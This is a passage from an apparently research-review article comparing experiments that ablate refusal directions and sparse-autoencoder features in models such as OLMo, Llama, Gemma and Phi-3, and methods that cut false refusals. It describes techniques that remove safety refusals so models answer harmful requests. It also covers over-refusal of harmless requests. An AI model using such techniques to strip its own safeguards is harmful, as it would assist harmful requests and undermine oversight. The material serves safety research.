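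A second experiment on OLMo used 120 judgement questions and 100 harmful requests, and ablated directions at only one layer. Judgement accuracy after ablating the refusal direction was within 0.007 of accuracy after random ablations. The interval for the difference, from −0.018 to 0.033, excludes a loss as large as Llama's. However, ablating the refusal direction at one layer raised the refusal rate from 62 to 78 per cent instead of suppressing refusal. The model switched from compliance to refusal on 33 requests and from refusal to compliance on 17.

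Ablating OLMo's judgement direction in the same way raised the refusal rate to 74 per cent, and all 12 requests that changed went from compliance to refusal. In this test, OLMo's refusals depended somewhat on its judgement direction, but its judgement did not depend on its refusal direction. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it could not have shown this one-way dependence.

### What does intervening on sparse features cost?

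Sparse autoencoders were supposed to allow more precise interventions, because each feature should represent one thing. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) reported discouraging results from an early test in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*. To strengthen refusal in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, they held one refusal feature at a high value while the model answered.

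| Measure (per cent) | Unaltered | Moderate amplification | Strong amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 58.3 | 90.7 | 96.0 |
| Harmless requests refused | 6.0 | 40.6 | 68.4 |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8 | 58.6 | 36.0 |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5 | 70.0 | 35.6 |

O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the model's benchmark answers, so refusals didn't cause its lower scores. On MMLU, it began to choose option C far more often than the others. Amplifying a refusal feature in Llama 3.1 8B also lowered accuracy, from 68.0 to 59.1 per cent on MMLU and from 78.9 to 60.7 per cent on GSM8K. The researchers suggested that refusal features might be deeply entangled with general ability.

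Their own control experiment suggests a different cause. When they amplified a feature for Western philosophy instead, benchmark scores fell at least as much, and the model claimed that the computer scientist Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Holding almost any feature at an unusually high value may do this kind of damage. The experiment is also weak evidence about suppression, because fixing a feature at a high value affects the model on every prompt, while setting it to zero has no effect on prompts where it is already inactive.

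Later work found that suppressing refusal had smaller side effects. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) identified sets of features in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B whose removal made the models answer harmful requests. Removing them raised the models' prediction error slightly more than ablating a single refusal direction did. Prakash and colleagues say the difference arises because the features represent many things besides refusal. Machine-written descriptions of the features support this, since most concern programming and punctuation.

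*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* reports selective effects, but its test was too small to rule out notable side effects. Suppressing harm-related features in Gemma 2 9B raised a compliance score by 0.85 on harmful requests and by only 0.05 on questions about the model itself. However, the confidence interval for the second figure runs from −0.25 to 0.35. The side effect could therefore be larger than the 0.20 increase on the same questions from suppressing self-reference features, which the experimenters had chosen for those questions.

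### Features that become active when others are removed

Most of the features that Prakash and colleagues identified (77 of 110 in Llama and 1,656 of 2,538 in Gemma) were inactive on the prompts where removing them seemed to matter. Setting an inactive feature to zero should do nothing. But when the researchers left these features out of the ablation, Llama answered 372 of 861 harmful prompts instead of about 600, and Gemma answered 103 instead of about 280.

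They conclude that removing the active features lets dormant ones switch on and restore the refusal. Earlier work on language models called this kind of compensation the hydra effect. In Llama, 74 per cent of the dormant features became active once the others were removed. When an equal number of randomly chosen active features were removed instead, Llama answered no harmful prompts and Gemma answered only five, so general disruption to the model is unlikely to explain why the ablation worked.

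It is less clear that the dormant features are backups for refusal. About 97 per cent of those that switched on in Llama did so at the first token, a marker that begins every text. These models process text from left to right, so a feature's activation there can't depend on whether the request that follows is harmful. The feature may still influence refusal, because later tokens can draw on it, but it may also be a by-product of altering the first token's activation.

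The evidence is better in Gemma, where the newly active features appeared on a wider range of tokens. When Prakash and colleagues amplified them at the opening marker and asked about the benefits of meditation, Gemma produced a warning that meditation was potentially harmful. With stronger amplification, it refused to discuss meditation. Llama produced only garbled text containing the word "no".

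Compensation may not require dedicated backup features. A sparse feature counts as active only above some threshold. A transformer rescales shortened activations, which strengthens what later layers compute from whatever remains and could push features just below the threshold over it. The counts also depend on the autoencoder. Prakash and colleagues cite a finding that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points share only about 30 per cent of their features.

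Knowing which features are active during a normal refusal is not enough to fully predict what will sustain refusal after an intervention. Predictions of side effects based on activations in the unaltered model have the same weakness.

### Can false refusals be reduced without losing warranted ones?

Joad and colleagues found that ablating a general safety direction pushed both false refusals and refusals of harmful requests towards zero, although many refusals for reasons other than safety remained.

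*Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024) presents a more selective method. It estimates a refusal vector r from harmful and harmless prompts, and a false-refusal vector f from harmless prompts that look harmful, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", and ordinary ones. It then removes the part of f that overlaps with r, where r has length one:

f′ = f − r(r·f)

Ablating f′ leaves the component along r unchanged at that layer, but some warranted refusals could still disappear. For example, if the model refuses when the components along r and f′ add up to more than 0.8, ablating f′ could bring the sum below that threshold.

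| Request | Along r | Along f′ | Total before | Total after ablating f′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless but looks harmful | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9, refused | 0.3, answered |
| Clearly harmful | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.6, refused | 1.0, refused |
| Mildly harmful | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2, refused | 0.6, answered |

After the ablation, the model no longer refuses the harmless request and still refuses the clearly harmful one, but it now answers the mildly harmful one. A test that used only clearly harmful requests would not reveal this. The method also can't correct a false refusal that comes from r itself, as when the model misclassifies a harmless request as harmful.

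Training can also separate the two kinds of refusal. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests with safe replies. The safe replies usually began with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" and then gave a reason. Kim and Kim compared these with replies that gave only the reason, and with a version in which the reason named the requested action.

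The table shows the percentage of requests that two of the models answered. Each cell gives two results, from AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct for harmful requests, and from XSTest and OKTest for harmless requests that look harmful.

| Training replies | Llama-3.1-8B, harmful | Llama-3.1-8B, harmless | Mistral-7B, harmful | Mistral-7B, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase and reason | 2, 2 | 39, 41 | 1, 0 | 49, 55 |
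| Reason only | 2, 6 | 71, 60 | 4, 6 | 75, 77 |
| Reason naming the request | 4, 5 | 80, 72 | 6, 8 | 83, 85 |

Leaving out the stock phrase greatly reduced false refusals but slightly increased compliance with plainly harmful requests on most of the tests above, especially in Mistral. Kim and Kim describe safety as comparable, and on four harder benchmarks that include jailbreaks, average compliance with harmful requests was almost the same with and without the phrase (20 and 21 per cent in Llama, 15 and 16 per cent in Mistral).

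Side effects on general ability were small on average, within a point across six benchmarks, but some individual scores changed more. On MMLU, the Llama model trained on reasons alone scored 5.8 points lower than the one trained on the full replies, while the Mistral model trained on reasons alone scored 4.3 points higher. Since these differences go in opposite directions, they may be due to chance variation between training runs.

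A further experiment suggests that the fixed opening matters more than the words of refusal. Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every reason, and Llama then answered only 44 and 46 per cent of the harmless requests, instead of 71 and 60. A fixed opening means the model can learn to start a safety reply whenever it sees a risky word, whereas without one it has to begin with something about the request.

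The experimenters also added stock phrases only to replies about requests containing one chosen word. After they did this for "shoot", Llama answered 72 per cent of harmless requests containing that word, down from 88. The effect was less specific for "money". Compliance with harmless requests about money fell from 60 to 36 per cent when they chose "money", but it also fell to 42 per cent when they chose any of the other words.

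Some of the overlap between refusal and topic may therefore come from the wording of the training replies. Kim and Kim measured behaviour and the influence of individual words, not refusal directions, so this remains a hypothesis. Estimating refusal directions in their models would test whether training on reasons alone reduces the overlap with risky topics.

### What would count as a clean removal?

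Before checking for side effects, experimenters need to confirm that refusal is gone. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) compared a common method, searching replies for stock phrases, with an independent judge on 160 replies. The search found only 57.5 per cent of the refusals because it missed those worded differently. At the highest steering strengths, the model's text collapsed into repetition, which the search counted as not refusing. Refusal can therefore seem to have been removed when the model is declining more subtly or has stopped making sense. Kim and Kim's models often decline without stock phrases, so a language model had to judge their replies.

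Test format also seems to affect refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) examined Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. When the models wrote open-ended answers, the tendency to refuse built up gradually through the layers. When they had to pick a letter, they committed to the correct one around the middle layers. This happened in all three subjects, even though the models' refusal rates on open-ended questions varied widely between subjects, so the format seems to be responsible for the difference.

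Benchmarks such as MMLU use a format that discourages refusal and consist mostly of harmless questions, on which ablation should have its smallest side effects. Good scores on these benchmarks show that ablation leaves ordinary question answering mostly intact, but they provide little evidence about how it affects answers to requests the model would have refused.

Reblitz-Richardson's moral scenarios come closer, but they are not the requests that the model stopped refusing after ablation. None of these experiments tested whether an ablated model would label the requests it had just answered as harmful. Experimenters could test this before and after ablation, using neutral answers such as A and B, and ablate random directions as a control. If the model gave the same labels but no longer refused, that would be much better evidence than an unchanged MMLU score that ablation had removed only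 refusal.
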